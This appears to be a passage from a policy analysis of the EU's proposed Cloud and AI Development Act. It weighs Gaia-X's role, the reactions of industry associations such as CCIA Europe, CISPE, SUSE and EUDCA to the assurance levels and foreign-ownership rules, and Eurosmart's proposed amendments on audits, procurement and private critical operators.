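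*Desmitificando Gaia-X* (2023), a set of slides from the Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es, already covered the Trust Framework, the clearing houses and the labels in September 2023, but the label scheme only went into operation at the summit in 2025. Ahle said there that Gaia-X was moving from pilots to "true operational deployment", according to an announcement that the Daily Squib reprinted. Seven months later, Gaia-X called its scheme the most advanced forerunner of the Act, although there had been little time to test it on difficult cases, such as a provider that changes owners after it receives a label.

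### What Gaia-X would gain

The benefit to Gaia-X would depend on how much weight the EU gave its criteria and labels. If the Commission only consulted the criteria when writing guidance, Gaia-X would gain little beyond recognition. If auditors accepted a Gaia-X Label as evidence for the criteria it covers, labelled providers would save time and others would have a reason to apply. Gaia-X would gain most if the law presumed that a service with a certain label meets a certain assurance level, because companies that wanted public contracts would then seek the label for that reason alone.

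Some of its partners would benefit too, because they would start with experience that their competitors lack. The position paper names OVHcloud, 3DS Outscale, T-Systems, Docaposte and Orange Business as directly involved in Gaia-X compliance and the catalogue. This creates a conflict of interest, since Gaia-X invites its members to help create the standards by which it judges services, and its policy rules committee decides which bodies may certify those services. The Act would bar its auditors from selling related services to the companies they audit. Gaia-X would need a similar separation if it took on a public role.

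The Act also threatens Gaia-X. Once the EU has its own assurance levels and a public register, a provider may see no reason to pay for a private label as well. Gaia-X's offer to help with implementation is therefore partly defensive. It may still be a good offer, because the Commission would otherwise have to develop some of the same tools from scratch.

In El Español's *Ulrich Ahle (Gaia-X)* (October 2026), Ahle said that data spaces have to survive when public funding ends. The EU's pandemic recovery funds, which paid for many such projects, were running out. A place in EU law would give Gaia-X steady demand as those subsidies end.

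By then its leadership and priorities were changing. In June its general assembly had included interoperability between data spaces, market adoption and trustworthy data for AI among the aims of what Gaia-X calls "Season 2.0". On 20 October it announced a change of leadership. A month later, El Español reported that Gaia-X had a new chief executive and was giving less priority to connecting data spaces. According to the newspaper, it would concentrate in 2027 on bringing its existing technology into use and applying it to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The reported shift is hard to square with the position paper, in which Gaia-X told lawmakers that interoperability "must remain a guiding principle".

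The association still attracted 400 participants from more than 30 countries to its Vienna summit that November, where it presented its plans for 2027, according to Leadersnet's *Gaia-X-Gipfel lockte 400 Teilnehmer aus über 30 Ländern nach Wien* (2026). But public bodies would rely on the Act's assurance levels for many years. Before the Commission based any part of them on Gaia-X's rules, it would need to know who would maintain those rules and who would pay for the work.

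## How other companies and associations responded in June 2026

Gaia-X left the question of foreign ownership open, but most other organisations that responded in June took a clear side. On 22 June Euronews republished, by agreement, Egle Markeviciute's EU Tech Loop article *EU's cloud and AI development act gets mixed reception*, an overview of the reactions.

Markeviciute cites five people and organisations. CCIA Europe, the European office of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, called the Act discriminatory. Nextcloud, a German software company, said it was not ambitious enough and wanted it to cover private companies too. The Polish technology lawyer Mikolaj Barczentewicz had argued for a risk-based law that lets member states take their own approach. Two members of the European Parliament disagreed about how far the EU should go. Jörgen Warborn of Sweden accepted stricter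 rules for national security but wanted less sensitive areas to stay open to foreign investment. Aura Salla of Finland wanted more centralised testing of where Europe depends on foreign technology.

"Mixed" fairly describes these five, but only CCIA Europe and Nextcloud speak for industry, so the article is weak evidence of where most companies stand. Markeviciute also gives her own view that the Commission could not triple data-centre capacity without "intrusive market engineering", and that the Act would "completely upend" how public bodies buy cloud services.

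Her account of the rules is mostly accurate but has important omissions and errors. She writes that buyers would have to assess a bidder's contribution to the European digital ecosystem. She omits that this criterion, called Union added value, cannot decide an award and counts only in tenders for innovative cloud services and AI systems, which makes the buying rules seem stricter than they are. She writes that national authorities would audit suppliers, but the Commission's proposal gives that job to independent auditors. Her summary of assurance level 2 leaves out the safeguards against foreign access and disruption, which are the hardest part of that level for a US-owned provider, so the level seems easier to meet than it is. She also applies the 12-month permit limit to strategic projects, although Article 13 sets it only for data centres in acceleration zones.

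### The case against ownership rules

CCIA Europe criticised the proposal in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026), published on 3 June, the day the Commission presented the Act. The association objected that the Commission would exclude trusted companies because of where they have their headquarters and how they organise themselves. It argued that European customers would then have fewer products to choose from, and that weaker suppliers would receive an "artificially reserved share of demand". It also said that foreign providers would have to reorganise their global operations around competing political ideas of sovereignty, without any gain in security.

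CCIA Europe wants "verifiable technical security criteria" instead of rules about origin. Two other associations made much the same demand that day. The Business Software Alliance, a global association of enterprise software companies, agreed that Europe has real problems with dependence and continuity of service. But BSA (2026) objected to judging providers by "ownership and control structures rather than objective security outcomes". It also criticised the rules on keeping data in Europe, the preference for certain supply chains in public tenders, and the Commission's power to tighten the requirements later.

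The German internet industry association, eco (2026), warned against "politically motivated whitelists". It was relying on reports of a draft, before the Commission had presented the Act, but its warning also applies to the published version. Under Article 18, the Commission would publish a list of the third countries that meet the Act's conditions for level 3. Setting the conditions in law limits political choice, but the Commission "may" admit a country that meets them and is not required to.

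The disagreement is about whether technical criteria can protect a customer from a foreign government. In *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act*, a legal analysis for the US publication Lawfare, Propp (2026) describes two ways US law could affect a European public body. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US law enforcement can order an American provider to produce data, and the provider must in principle comply even if the data are in Europe. US sanctions could also force a provider to stop serving a European customer, which people in this debate call the "kill switch".

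Technical measures work better against the first danger. If a ministry encrypts its files and keeps the only keys, a US provider cannot hand over readable data, and an auditor can check this. The protection is weaker when the provider also has to process the data, since most programs need to decrypt data before they can work on it. Encryption also does not stop a parent company from withholding updates or switching off a service. A European subsidiary could try to guard against that by keeping its own copy of the software and staff who can run it independently, but its owner would still control its budget and appoint its managers.

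The shutdown risk became prominent in Europe after February 2025, when the United States sanctioned officials of the International Criminal Court. According to Propp, the officials lost access to Visa and Mastercard payments and to online marketplaces such as Amazon and Airbnb. The episode shows that companies will cut off people in Europe when US law requires it. However, it involved individuals and consumer services, so it is weaker evidence of how a US provider would treat a government's cloud contract.

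Ownership is also an imperfect test. Canadian prosecutors ordered the French provider OVHcloud to supply data for a criminal case, and Propp notes that the company has publicly acknowledged complying with the CLOUD Act and similar foreign laws. A European provider with business abroad can therefore face some of the same orders as an American one. The European Commission partly addresses this risk in Annex II. From level 2 upwards, an EU provider with a subsidiary in a third country must separate the two legally, technically and organisationally. The Commission thus assesses whether European companies can withstand foreign orders, but from level 3 it excludes most foreign-controlled companies without giving them the same assessment.

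CCIA Europe could also have cited FedRAMP, the US government's own graded scheme for cloud security. Propp points out that foreign companies can qualify for its highest level.

### Whether the Act excludes foreign providers "by default"

CCIA Europe claims that member states would have to require levels that non-EU vendors "would be unable to meet by default", under a framework "no international provider could possibly satisfy". This is correct for level 4, and for level 3 unless the Commission adopts a decision under Article 18. It is wrong for levels 1 and 2, which accept foreign-controlled providers that meet certain conditions.

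The Commission's main reply is that most public contracts would fall under levels 1 and 2. At the launch, Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said that public services would mostly need these two levels, and that levels 3 and 4 were for "extremely critical areas", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. The Commission's impact assessment estimates that 70% of public-sector use cases would need level 1, 20% level 2, 9% level 3 and 1% level 4, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*.

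On these figures, 90% of use cases would stay open to foreign-controlled providers in principle. But the Commission based the estimate on discussions with only three public authorities. The estimate also counts use cases rather than spending, and one defence system can cost more than hundreds of municipal websites. The actual split would depend on risk assessments that governments have not yet carried out.

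The 90% figure also depends on US companies being able to qualify for levels 1 and 2. The Commission says US hyperscalers generally already have suitable offers for level 1. Propp is less sure, because some US rules on cyber incidents may conflict with the level 1 condition about reporting unexploited software flaws.

According to the impact assessment, non-European companies "could also be eligible" at level 2 if they demonstrate the absence of interference by a third country. The CLOUD Act and US sanctions law make this hard to demonstrate. US providers would lose access to about 10% of use cases if they pass at both levels, and 30% if they fail at level 2. A strict reading of the rule on software flaws would shut them out of almost everything, apart from contracts under the exceptions. Only this last outcome would match CCIA Europe's wording, and it is the furthest from what the Commission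 says it intends.

The Commission has been inconsistent about level 3. Virkkunen told journalists that level 3 was "very difficult" for US companies to reach because of the CLOUD Act, which implies that a change in US law could help them. But the Commission writes in its impact assessment that the requirements would prevent any provider with a parent company outside the EU from reaching level 3 or 4. Virkkunen's version is closer to the proposed law, because Article 18 allows an exception at level 3.

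Lauwereys (2026) reports in *EU's Cloud and AI Development Act will increase dependency on US tech*, for the news service MLex, that in early July the Commission also replied that sovereignty depends on the innovation and technology involved, not on a provider's nationality. This is only partly convincing. The legal test is whether a firm established outside the EU controls the provider, so a company with its head office in Paris and an American majority owner would fail at level 3, while a French-owned company with an office in New York could pass. But that test still depends on where the owner comes from, and the Commission would do better to defend this than to deny it.

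### Fragmentation and Article 18

CCIA Europe predicts "fragmented discrimination across Europe in 27 different ways", because each government would decide which public activities need which level. It conflates those decisions with certification, which would become less fragmented under the Act because one recognition would count everywhere in the EU.

Demand could still differ between countries. One government might put hospital records at level 2 while its neighbour chooses level 3. A US-owned provider could then sell the same service on only one side of the border. The Commission's powers to prescribe the method and correct a government's choice should limit these differences. CCIA Europe mentions neither power, and accuses the Commission of telling governments to discriminate while avoiding responsibility for the result. That accusation is harder to sustain because the Commission can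 overrule a government.

The association also calls Article 18 an "impossible standard" that no major technology-producing nation meets, "including the European Union itself". The remark about the EU has some basis. Propp reports that Belgium, Denmark, France, Ireland and Spain, among others, can compel companies to produce evidence located abroad. Propp also reports that EU sanctions have led a US cloud provider to suspend service to a sanctioned customer outside the EU at least once. Some European providers might fail the same conditions if another country applied them.

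A double standard does not make the conditions impossible to meet. The article exempts sanctions that are legitimate under EU or national law, so applying only those would not disqualify a country. CCIA Europe does not name a law in Japan, Canada or any other country that would disqualify that country. Propp thinks the ban on forced shutdowns is the likely obstacle for the United States, which already has an EU adequacy decision covering some transfers of personal data.

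On 8 June CCIA and three other associations wrote to the member states' telecommunications ministers, who were due to meet the next day. The other signatories of the *Joint statement by international industry associations* (2026) were the Tech Council of Australia, the Canada EU Trade and Investment Association and the Japan Association of New Economy. They asked ministers to have the proposal "revised" in line with non-discrimination, proportionality and openness to key trade partners. The letter is milder than the press release of 3 June, in which CCIA Europe had called on Parliament and the Council to "abandon" the proposal.

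The change of tone may reflect the audience, or the need to agree on a text with three partners. The letter also brings in countries that have a realistic interest in Article 18. A Japanese or Canadian provider could gain a good deal from easier conditions for associated countries, even if US companies remained outside. CCIA and its partners did not ask for such conditions in the letter, but their interests could diverge if the Commission began to admit countries one at a time.

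### The argument that the Act is too weak

CISPE, the association of European cloud infrastructure providers that promised to bring services into line with Gaia-X's rules, had lobbied for the Act before it appeared. CISPE's *Put Cloud Sovereignty, Resilience, and Fair Competition at the Heart of CADA* (2026) announced a letter to Virkkunen in March from 24 or 25 chief executives of European cloud and digital companies (the press release gives both numbers). The executives wanted the law to curb the growing dominance of overseas providers.

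CISPE gave the proposal a lukewarm response. Its *Europe Takes a Tentative Step Towards Strategic Autonomy* (2026), published on 4 June, praises the definitions at level 3 and above as strong. But CISPE says almost any vendor can meet levels 1 and 2, and that nobody should be allowed to call them "sovereign". Otherwise, it expects more sovereignty washing.

The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the Technological Sovereignty Package* promises a clear definition of sovereignty and "no more sovereign washing". But in *72 mentions of "sovereignty," zero definitions* (2026), the journalist Isabelle Szczepanski counted 72 uses of "sovereign" or "sovereignty" in the proposal and found no definition.

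The European Commission comes close to defining sovereign services in the financial statement attached to the Act, where it describes them as services whose provision is beyond the reach of foreign policies that could lead to data access or interruptions. A hyperscaler's level 1 service does not fit that description, because level 1 does not require the provider to have protection against either. The Commission's own wording therefore supports CISPE's position.

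CISPE also complains that a public body would not have to check whether a European service exists before it buys from a foreign-controlled provider. The text supports this complaint, since an authority has to look for alternatives only when it wants an exception from the assurance levels. It can buy from a hyperscaler that has recognition at the required level without considering anyone else. CISPE asks for a "duty to look", which it distinguishes from a duty to prefer European offers. A duty to look would be easier to defend in a trade dispute, but it might have little effect, because an IT department that wants to stay with its supplier can look at European offers and reject them all.

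According to Propp, the French data protection authority and courts concluded in 2023 that only Microsoft had the capabilities to run France's Health Data Hub, a store of residents' medical data. France has since decided to move it to a French provider. A duty to look for alternatives would have changed little in 2023, because the authorities had already looked and found nothing suitable, but repeating the search a few years later might have helped.

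CISPE's most technical objection concerns subcontractors. The level 3 ban on third-country control also covers subcontractors involved in the service. But in a separate paragraph of Annex II, the European Commission counts only subcontractors that have a direct contract with the provider and may need access to classified or sensitive information. Suppose a European reseller wins a ministry's contract and runs the service on servers that a US-owned company operates in Frankfurt. If the reseller encrypts the data, it can argue that the US-owned company never needs access to anything sensitive and so does not count as a subcontractor. The ban would then not apply to that company, although it could still switch the servers off.

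An auditor might still catch this when checking who controls the reseller, since a company with no servers of its own depends heavily on its supplier. But that relies on the auditor's judgement, and the definition encourages the arrangement. The gap is narrower at level 2, where the definition has no condition about sensitive information and the only firms not covered are those further down the chain, without a direct contract. CISPE is right that lawmakers should close the gap.

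CISPE also writes that the Commission would recognise providers and then list services "that were never individually checked". That claim fits the text less well, because the auditor gives an opinion on a particular service and the public register lists services. The Act's wording is careless, though, as Article 17 is titled "Recognition of cloud computing service providers". CISPE has a better case when it asks for detailed audit results to be public, since the Act requires only the register and the level 1 self-assessments to be open to everyone.

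CISPE also says, incorrectly, that any country can designate a vendor as sovereign, while only the country with the vendor's European headquarters can enforce the rules. The country of establishment does both. Other countries can object to a draft recognition, and under Article 28 they can later ask the responsible authority to investigate a provider and expect an answer within two months. Individual vendors have no such right, and CISPE wants them to have one so they can challenge a competitor's status.

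### Open source, private companies and a reserved market

Within hours of the Act's launch, Andreas Prins wrote *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* for SUSE, a European company that sells open-source software to businesses. It lists eight strengths, including the four assurance levels, a network of public open-source offices and a €2 billion budget, though the budget belongs to the EU's separate open-source strategy. Prins takes these strengths as proof that the Commission has adopted large parts of SUSE's vision. He also writes that every member state is "now legally required" to support open cloud technology, but this will be true only if Parliament and the Council adopt the relevant article.

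His criticism concerns Article 41. The article's title contains the phrase "open source first", but its text only requires member states to "encourage" public bodies to use open-source software, taking cost, security and functionality into account. SUSE wants an enforceable procedure. Before buying proprietary software, an authority would have to find out whether a suitable open-source product exists, document its search and justify any choice that creates dependence.

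This resembles CISPE's duty to look, but the two could lead to different purchases. A European company's proprietary cloud would meet CISPE's requirement but not SUSE's. An American-owned service built entirely on open-source code could pass SUSE's check and still be subject to US sanctions. Prins calls open source the only condition under which European sovereignty becomes real. Open code lets a customer inspect a program and move to another operator, which reduces the damage if the first one leaves. But it doesn't protect against a sudden shutdown unless another operator is ready to take over.

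Nextcloud's demand to include private companies goes furthest, at least in Markeviciute's short summary. Article 31 leaves risk assessments voluntary for firms in critical sectors for now, so Nextcloud would not yet gain new private customers from it. CCIA Europe also objects to the article, because it fears that banks and energy companies would have to leave trusted suppliers. Its members would not know whether the Commission might later extend the rules to their customers, and it wants any extension to go through the full legislative process. Virkkunen responded by recommending that companies in these sectors carry out the assessments anyway.

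Nextcloud had earlier joined about 100 companies in signing an open letter from the EuroStack initiative, a campaign for European digital infrastructure. Nextcloud's *Now is the time* summarises the letter's goals as "Buy European" and a fund for sovereign technology. By that standard, the Act offers little, since Union added value would give European content only a small bonus in some tenders.

According to Propp, OVHcloud, one of Europe's larger providers, estimates that it could reach a competitive scale if 15% of public procurement in Europe were closed to foreign competitors. The Commission expects only 10% of use cases to need level 3 or 4. The percentages measure different things, since the 10% does not reflect the value of contracts, but comparing them helps explain why European providers can praise the strict levels and still find the Act insufficient.

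The Commission answers this side by pointing to its high target, which is for European providers to hold 30% of the European cloud market by 2035, twice their present share. But Agence Europe found that even the most optimistic of three scenarios in the impact assessment projects only 17%. The middle scenario, which keeps the share at 15%, is called the "baseline", so the three probably describe the market without the Act. If so, the new rules would have to produce nearly all of the growth to 30%. That is a lot to expect, because the public sector is only one part of the market and foreign-controlled providers could still compete for most of its contracts.

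Some journalists also found the Act lenient. Techzine's *EU cloud plans in CADA are ambitious but spare the US* appeared while CCIA Europe was describing the same text as a shutdown of the single market. The two judgements are closer than they sound, because Techzine's fits levels 1 and 2, while CCIA Europe's exaggerates what happens at levels 3 and 4.

In June CISPE complained that the lower sovereignty levels were too easy to reach. By 1 July, Lauwereys reported, it had hardened its position and was warning that the Act would increase dependence on US technology, because most independent European providers could not meet the conditions for sovereignty. The two complaints are compatible, since hyperscalers may reach the lower levels with little effort while a small European provider may lack the money for level 3 audits or run on American software that it could not replace in time for level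 4. In that case, stricter criteria alone would not help European providers, and CISPE would have to choose between demanding rules and rules its members can meet.

### Support for the data-centre measures

The European Data Centre Association (EUDCA) was the most positive of the trade bodies. EUDCA (2026) welcomed the national strategies, the acceleration zones with their single information points, and the special status for strategic projects. It asked for expert taskforces to speed up permits and for clearer deadlines at each stage of the procedure. It added that the Act will work only if Europe also modernises its power grids, trains more workers and secures renewable energy and non-drinking water for cooling.

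The request for clearer deadlines is reasonable. The European Commission sets a 12-month limit for permits in acceleration zones. The target in the financial statement is for all permits across the EU, including access to land and energy, to take less than 18 months by 2030, but no article gives developers a right to this. The financial statement also still gives the Commission's earlier date of 2030 for tripling capacity.

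EUDCA and Markeviciute disagree about the burden on operators. Markeviciute writes that operators must adopt standardised EU sustainability indicators, and counts this among "extensive new compliance burdens" that could make the 12-month limit meaningless. EUDCA welcomes the rule. Under Article 11, governments that set sustainability requirements in acceleration zones must use indicators from the existing energy-efficiency rules, which many operators already report. EUDCA's reading is closer to the text, and its members would have to do the reporting. Markeviciute is more persuasive on physical limits, such as the small number of specialised builders.

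EUDCA does not mention the assurance levels. Its members include both European and international data-centre operators, and the Act's building rules apply equally to both. Taking a position on foreign ownership could have divided the members and would not have helped the association on permits.

*Europe's Cloud and AI Development Act*, an opinion piece published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, argues that the supply of European cloud services will stay too small unless European markets provide risk capital on a scale comparable to British and American markets. Faster permits would not solve that problem. Warborn made a related point when he called for better prospects of a return on investment. The dispute over levels 3 and 4 is about who may serve the cloud market, but if they are right, European companies do not yet have the money to supply it.

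### Who speaks for European industry

These organisations all claim to act in Europe's interest, but they represent different companies. CCIA and its partners write on behalf of companies from Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and other partner economies. The other three signatories are Australian, Canadian and Japanese, so the American companies are presumably CCIA's members. They invest and employ people in the EU, as the signatories stress, and many European firms build on their services. They also stand to lose the most from the Act.

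If European industry were defined by location, it would include American companies with data centres in Europe, since a data centre in Ireland, for example, employs people there and pays local suppliers. Defining it by ownership would leave mainly the companies that CISPE, SUSE and Nextcloud speak for, which expect to gain customers from stricter rules.

European ownership does not make a company independent of American technology either. SUSE argues for European sovereignty but also sells an AI product with the US chip company Nvidia. It advertises the product on the page of its follow-up post on the negotiations, *The New EU Open Source Strategy is the Best in the World* (Nummelin Carlberg, 2026). This is consistent with the Act, because hardware does not affect the assurance levels, but it suggests that few European suppliers could do without foreign partners.

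Carmakers, banks, hospitals and other buyers of cloud services make up the largest part of European industry, but they hardly appear in these first statements. They would be affected by higher prices as well as by a foreign shutdown. CCIA Europe and eco warn of harm to European companies, and CISPE says buyers need protection from misleading labels, but all three are supplier organisations describing what customers need. Associations with broader membership were more cautious. The German digital association Bitkom, in a summary of its position, *Cloud AI Development Act*, welcomes the proposal and asks for openness to trusted partners "without diluting the framework".

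### Verdicts and demands

The table covers the organisations that took a position in June. Nextcloud's entry is based on Markeviciute's summary, and the other entries are based on the organisations' own texts.

| Organisation | Whom it represents | Verdict | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA Europe | Technology companies, including US ones | Discriminatory | Replace rules on origin with technical security criteria |
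| BSA | Enterprise software companies worldwide | Right aim, wrong instruments | Judge security outcomes instead of ownership |
| eco | Internet industry, based in Germany | Risk of protectionism (written before publication) | Proportionate, technically verifiable criteria |
| EUDCA | European and international data-centre operators, their suppliers and national associations | Important first step | Clear permit deadlines, better grids and more skilled workers |
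| CISPE | Cloud infrastructure providers in Europe | Tentative step with loopholes | Stop calling levels 1 and 2 sovereign; make buyers look at European offers |
| SUSE | Itself, an open-source software company | Strong on direction, weak on obligation | A binding check for open-source alternatives |
| Nextcloud | Itself, a German software company | Not ambitious enough | Extend the rules to the private sector |

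Most of these organisations reacted within two days to a proposal of 129 pages plus annexes, so their statements are a good guide to their first priorities. Each had room for only a few points and picked those that most affect its members or business. CCIA Europe focused on the ownership rules and Article 31, EUDCA on permits, and SUSE on a single article on open source.

The statements are less reliable on what the Act would do. CCIA Europe ignored the levels its members could reach, CISPE overlooked a right of objection that was already in the text, and eco had only reports of a draft. Press releases also hide disagreement within an association, which matters most for bodies like EUDCA, whose European-owned and foreign-owned members compete with each other. Positions also changed quickly. CCIA Europe went from calling for the Act to be abandoned to calling for it to be revised within five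 days, and CISPE became more hostile within a month. None of the six organisations that published their own texts estimated how much they or their members would gain or lose.

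## Which changes industry wants and how lawmakers have responded

Eurosmart, an association of the European cybersecurity industry, published the most detailed set of proposed amendments in June 2026. Its paper, *Making CADA Deliver*, contains 20 numbered amendments, each with an explanation. Writing an amendment is harder than criticising a rule in a press statement, because the amendment has to fit the rest of the law and anyone can check what it would do.

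Connect Europe (2026), which represents telecoms operators, followed in November with requests on permits, energy and the reach of the sovereignty rules. Bitkom set out its proposals in an undated paper responding to the published Act. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology companies, acted before all of them. In *For Approval*, it invited members to vote on a draft policy paper in May, before there was an official text to amend.

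### Foreign control and trusted countries

The Commission would keep foreign-controlled providers out of level 3 unless it has admitted their home country under Article 18. Eurosmart proposes removing this exception in its amendment 4. It argues that level 3 should show customers that no foreign state or company controls the provider. Under the Commission's text, a customer would have to find out whether a level 3 provider had qualified as a European-controlled company or through Article 18.

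Bitkom, by contrast, wants openness to trusted partners, as do the Australian, Canadian and Japanese associations that signed CCIA's June letter to ministers. Companies from countries such as Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom would lose most from amendment 4, because they have at least some chance of a favourable decision. US companies would lose little, because the United States would probably not meet the conditions anyway.

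The wording of amendment 4 is flawed. Eurosmart only replaces "level 3" in Article 18 with "levels 1 and 2", but foreign-controlled providers can already reach those levels without a decision on their home country. A court might read the new sentence as an extra condition. A US hyperscaler would then need a decision in favour of the United States before it could sell a level 1 service to a town council. That would be far more drastic than Eurosmart's explanation suggests, since it discusses only level 3. On a milder reading, Article 18 would merely permit what is already allowed. Eurosmart also leaves the matching exception for level 3 in Annex II. Deleting both the article and the exception would achieve what Eurosmart describes.

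Amendment 15 is better drafted. The Commission's proposal would let a public body allow its data to leave the EU at levels 2 and 3. Eurosmart would delete that option, which would also remove most of the contradiction in the annexes over data produced by using the service. It would inconvenience buyers with a good reason to keep data abroad, such as a foreign ministry whose embassies on other continents need fast access to their files.

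Eurosmart wants stricter rules than the Commission on who owns a provider, but not on whose software the provider runs. None of Eurosmart's 20 amendments changes the criteria on foreign software or the citizenship of staff. At level 3, amendment 4 would even protect European-owned companies that run on licensed US software from competition by Japanese or British rivals.

CCIA Europe had already softened its call to abandon the Act in June. By 8 October its parent association, CCIA, had a paper online with a more constructive title, *Making the Cloud and AI Development Act work: Expanding capacity, preserving choice*. The title suggests CCIA now expects the Act to pass in some form.

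### Stricter audits and what they would cost

The Commission has written detailed rules on auditors' independence, but Eurosmart objects that the Commission does not require them to be accredited. Under amendments 1 and 6, a national accreditation body would have to approve every auditor. These bodies already check the competence of testing laboratories and certification companies in each member state.

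Auditors would have to prove competence in eight fields, including cloud architecture, software supply chains, company ownership and the use of customer data to train AI. Few firms cover all of these today. An accountancy firm can trace shareholdings but may never have inspected source code, while a security laboratory is likely to lack experience in tracing ownership. Accreditation would make it harder for a provider to choose a lenient auditor, but it would also reduce the number of auditors in the first years, when the Commission's timetable is already tight. If no auditor were accredited by the time the buying rules began to apply, no service could reach level 2.

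Eurosmart's Amendment 3 would limit each recognition to three years, whereas the Commission sets no expiry date. To renew, the provider would submit an "updated assessment". If that means a new audit, the provider would have to change auditors each time, because the Commission's rule excludes any auditor that has audited the same provider in the previous ten years. A provider that first qualified in 2028 would need a new auditor in 2031, 2034 and 2037, and could return to the first only in 2040. It would need four accredited auditors, which might be more than a small country has. Eurosmart could avoid this by letting the original auditor handle renewals, but that would weaken the independence rule.

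Amendment 2 is meant to reduce costs by letting auditors reuse evidence from cybersecurity certification, so that a provider does not have to prove the same thing twice. However, Eurosmart adds that recognition "shall neither require nor preclude" an EU cybersecurity certificate. Annex II requires one from level 2 upwards, once the EU's certification scheme exists. Read literally, the amendment would abolish that requirement. Eurosmart presumably did not intend this, since it represents cybersecurity companies.

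Eurosmart also worries that two auditors could judge the same service differently. Under amendment 7, European standards bodies would write technical standards for the criteria. A service that met such a standard would get a "presumption of conformity", meaning the authority would have to assume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement unless someone shows otherwise. Gaia-X would gain most from this kind of legal effect, but it is not one of the EU's official standards bodies. Its rules could get this status only if one of those bodies adopted them, or if the Commission copied them into the "common specifications" that Eurosmart would allow where standards are missing or late.

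Eurosmart asks for some things that the Commission has already proposed. It says there is no provision for keeping Annexes II and III up to date and suggests a review at least every three years, but the proposal requires one every 18 months. It also says there is no mechanism to check providers after recognition, although the proposal includes a yearly review of the audit and a duty to report material changes. Eurosmart wrote the paper within four weeks of the proposal, which probably explains these errors.

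The accreditation and renewal rules would add costs for every provider above level 1. Small providers would be hit hardest because they have fewer sales to cover the price of an audit. Apart from the reuse of evidence, Eurosmart proposes no relief on audits for small providers, though it would help them when they bid for contracts.

### Small firms and public tenders

The Commission wants governments to aim to award at least 25% of their cloud and AI procurement to innovative small and medium-sized companies. Eurosmart's amendment 16 would raise the figure to 35%. For a country that spends €400 million a year on such services, the target would rise from €100 million to €140 million. It would still be only a target, because Eurosmart proposes no penalty for missing it.

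Two of its other ideas would probably change more in practice. Amendment 20 would make it normal to divide large contracts into lots, so that a small firm could bid for the backup service without running a ministry's whole cloud. A buyer could still award a single contract if it had objective reasons. But a public body with several suppliers has to make their services work together, and when something fails, each supplier can blame another. Amendment 19 would have authorities check before a significant tender whether their requirements are proportionate and whether small firms can meet them.

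Eurosmart also wants a training programme for small bidders, and wants the national SME Envoys, officials who represent small businesses within government, to help monitor how these firms fare. These measures would cost little, but their effect would depend on how seriously each government takes them.

Union added value gets little attention. Eurosmart keeps the Commission's limit on its weight and only asks governments to report each year on how buyers apply these criteria. The report, proposed in amendment 13, would also cover how often buyers use each assurance level and the number and value of contracts that go to recognised services. These figures would fill a gap, because the Commission's estimate of demand for each level leaves out how much money is involved.

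Amendment 14 concerns joint purchases with neighbouring countries. The Commission would let a steering committee admit public bodies from candidate countries and from the four countries of the European Free Trade Association (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland) without a special treaty. Eurosmart wants an international agreement and a published assessment by the Commission first. A Ukrainian ministry could then wait years to join. The case for these conditions is weak, because the bodies would buy cloud services rather than supply them, and more buyers would give the group more bargaining power.

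### What a private energy company would have to do

Eurosmart's Amendment 10 would change the Act's reach more than any of its other proposals. It would make the voluntary assessments in Article 31 mandatory and allow only level 3 or 4 services to be bought for essential work.

The table compares the duties of a hypothetical privately owned company that runs a regional electricity network. The company uses a US hyperscaler for software that predicts demand and helps balance the network, for customer accounts, and for staff email.

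| Question | Commission's Article 31 | Eurosmart's amendment 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Must the company assess its cloud services? | No, but it may | Yes, if they support its essential service |
| Which services may it buy? | Any, including services without recognition | Only level 3 or 4 for its essential service |
| When must it repeat the assessment? | No duty | Periodically, and after a major change to the service, its provider, its owners, its subcontractors or its use |
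| Are there exceptions for cost or lack of supply? | None needed | None |
| How long does it have to change provider? | No duty to change | No period given |
| Can the Commission add duties later? | Yes | Yes |

The company would first have to work out whether the amendment covers it. The heading refers to "essential entities", but the text covers all private entities listed in Annex I of the NIS2 Directive. Annex I includes both large electricity companies, which are normally "essential" under NIS2, and medium-sized ones, which are usually only "important". A medium-sized network operator would therefore fall under the text but not the heading.

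It would then have to decide which of its three cloud services support the electricity supply. The balancing software clearly does, and customer accounts probably do not. Email is harder to classify, because engineers may use it to coordinate repairs during a power cut. Eurosmart does not define "supporting", and a cautious company might include nearly everything.

For each of these services, the company would use the method that the Commission prescribes for governments to assess the risks of a shutdown, foreign control, foreign access to data and dependence on a single supplier. But it would have to choose a level 3 or level 4 service, even if it found that level 2 safeguards were enough for its balancing software. It would therefore have to leave the US hyperscaler, which cannot reach level 3 because of its ownership.

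This would put the company under a stricter rule than a public body doing the same job. A government may decide that level 2 is enough for a public electricity network, and the public operator could then keep a US-owned provider that has passed the audit. It could also use the exceptions for disproportionate cost or a lack of suitable services, and would have up to 12 months to change providers if it had to. The private company across the regional border would have none of these options.

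Eurosmart has a good argument for including private companies, since a blackout caused by a cloud failure does the same damage whoever owns the network. This supports requiring private companies to carry out the assessment, but it does not justify a fixed minimum of level 3, because the purpose of an assessment is to find out how much protection a service needs. Bitkom instead proposes that levels be based on risk and reflect how sensitive each use is. A compromise could require private companies to assess their services and then apply the same levels and exceptions as for comparable public bodies.

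The fixed minimum could also conflict with trade law. The Commission relies on a public-order exception that applies to public contracts, but an order to private companies to avoid foreign-owned suppliers would fall under the World Trade Organization's agreement on services. That agreement's own public-order exception covers only a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. The EU could probably argue that such a threat exists for the software that balances an electricity network, but hardly for every service that might support it.

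Telecoms operators have given the clearest warning from potential customers. Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements* reports that the association has reservations about extending mandatory requirements to private critical operators. Many of its members sell cloud services and could gain customers from the rule. But telecoms networks are also on the NIS2 list, and Connect Europe describes its members as some of the heaviest and fastest-growing users of cloud and AI services, which they need to manage their networks. Its call for caution suggests that it sees drawbacks for its members as well as possible new business.

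CCIA Europe instead objects that private companies might have to choose less competitive suppliers. On this question, European telecoms operators and an association with US members share some concerns. This is an exception to the broad division that Parliament's research service describes between supportive EU stakeholders and mostly non-EU critics who call the proposal discriminatory.

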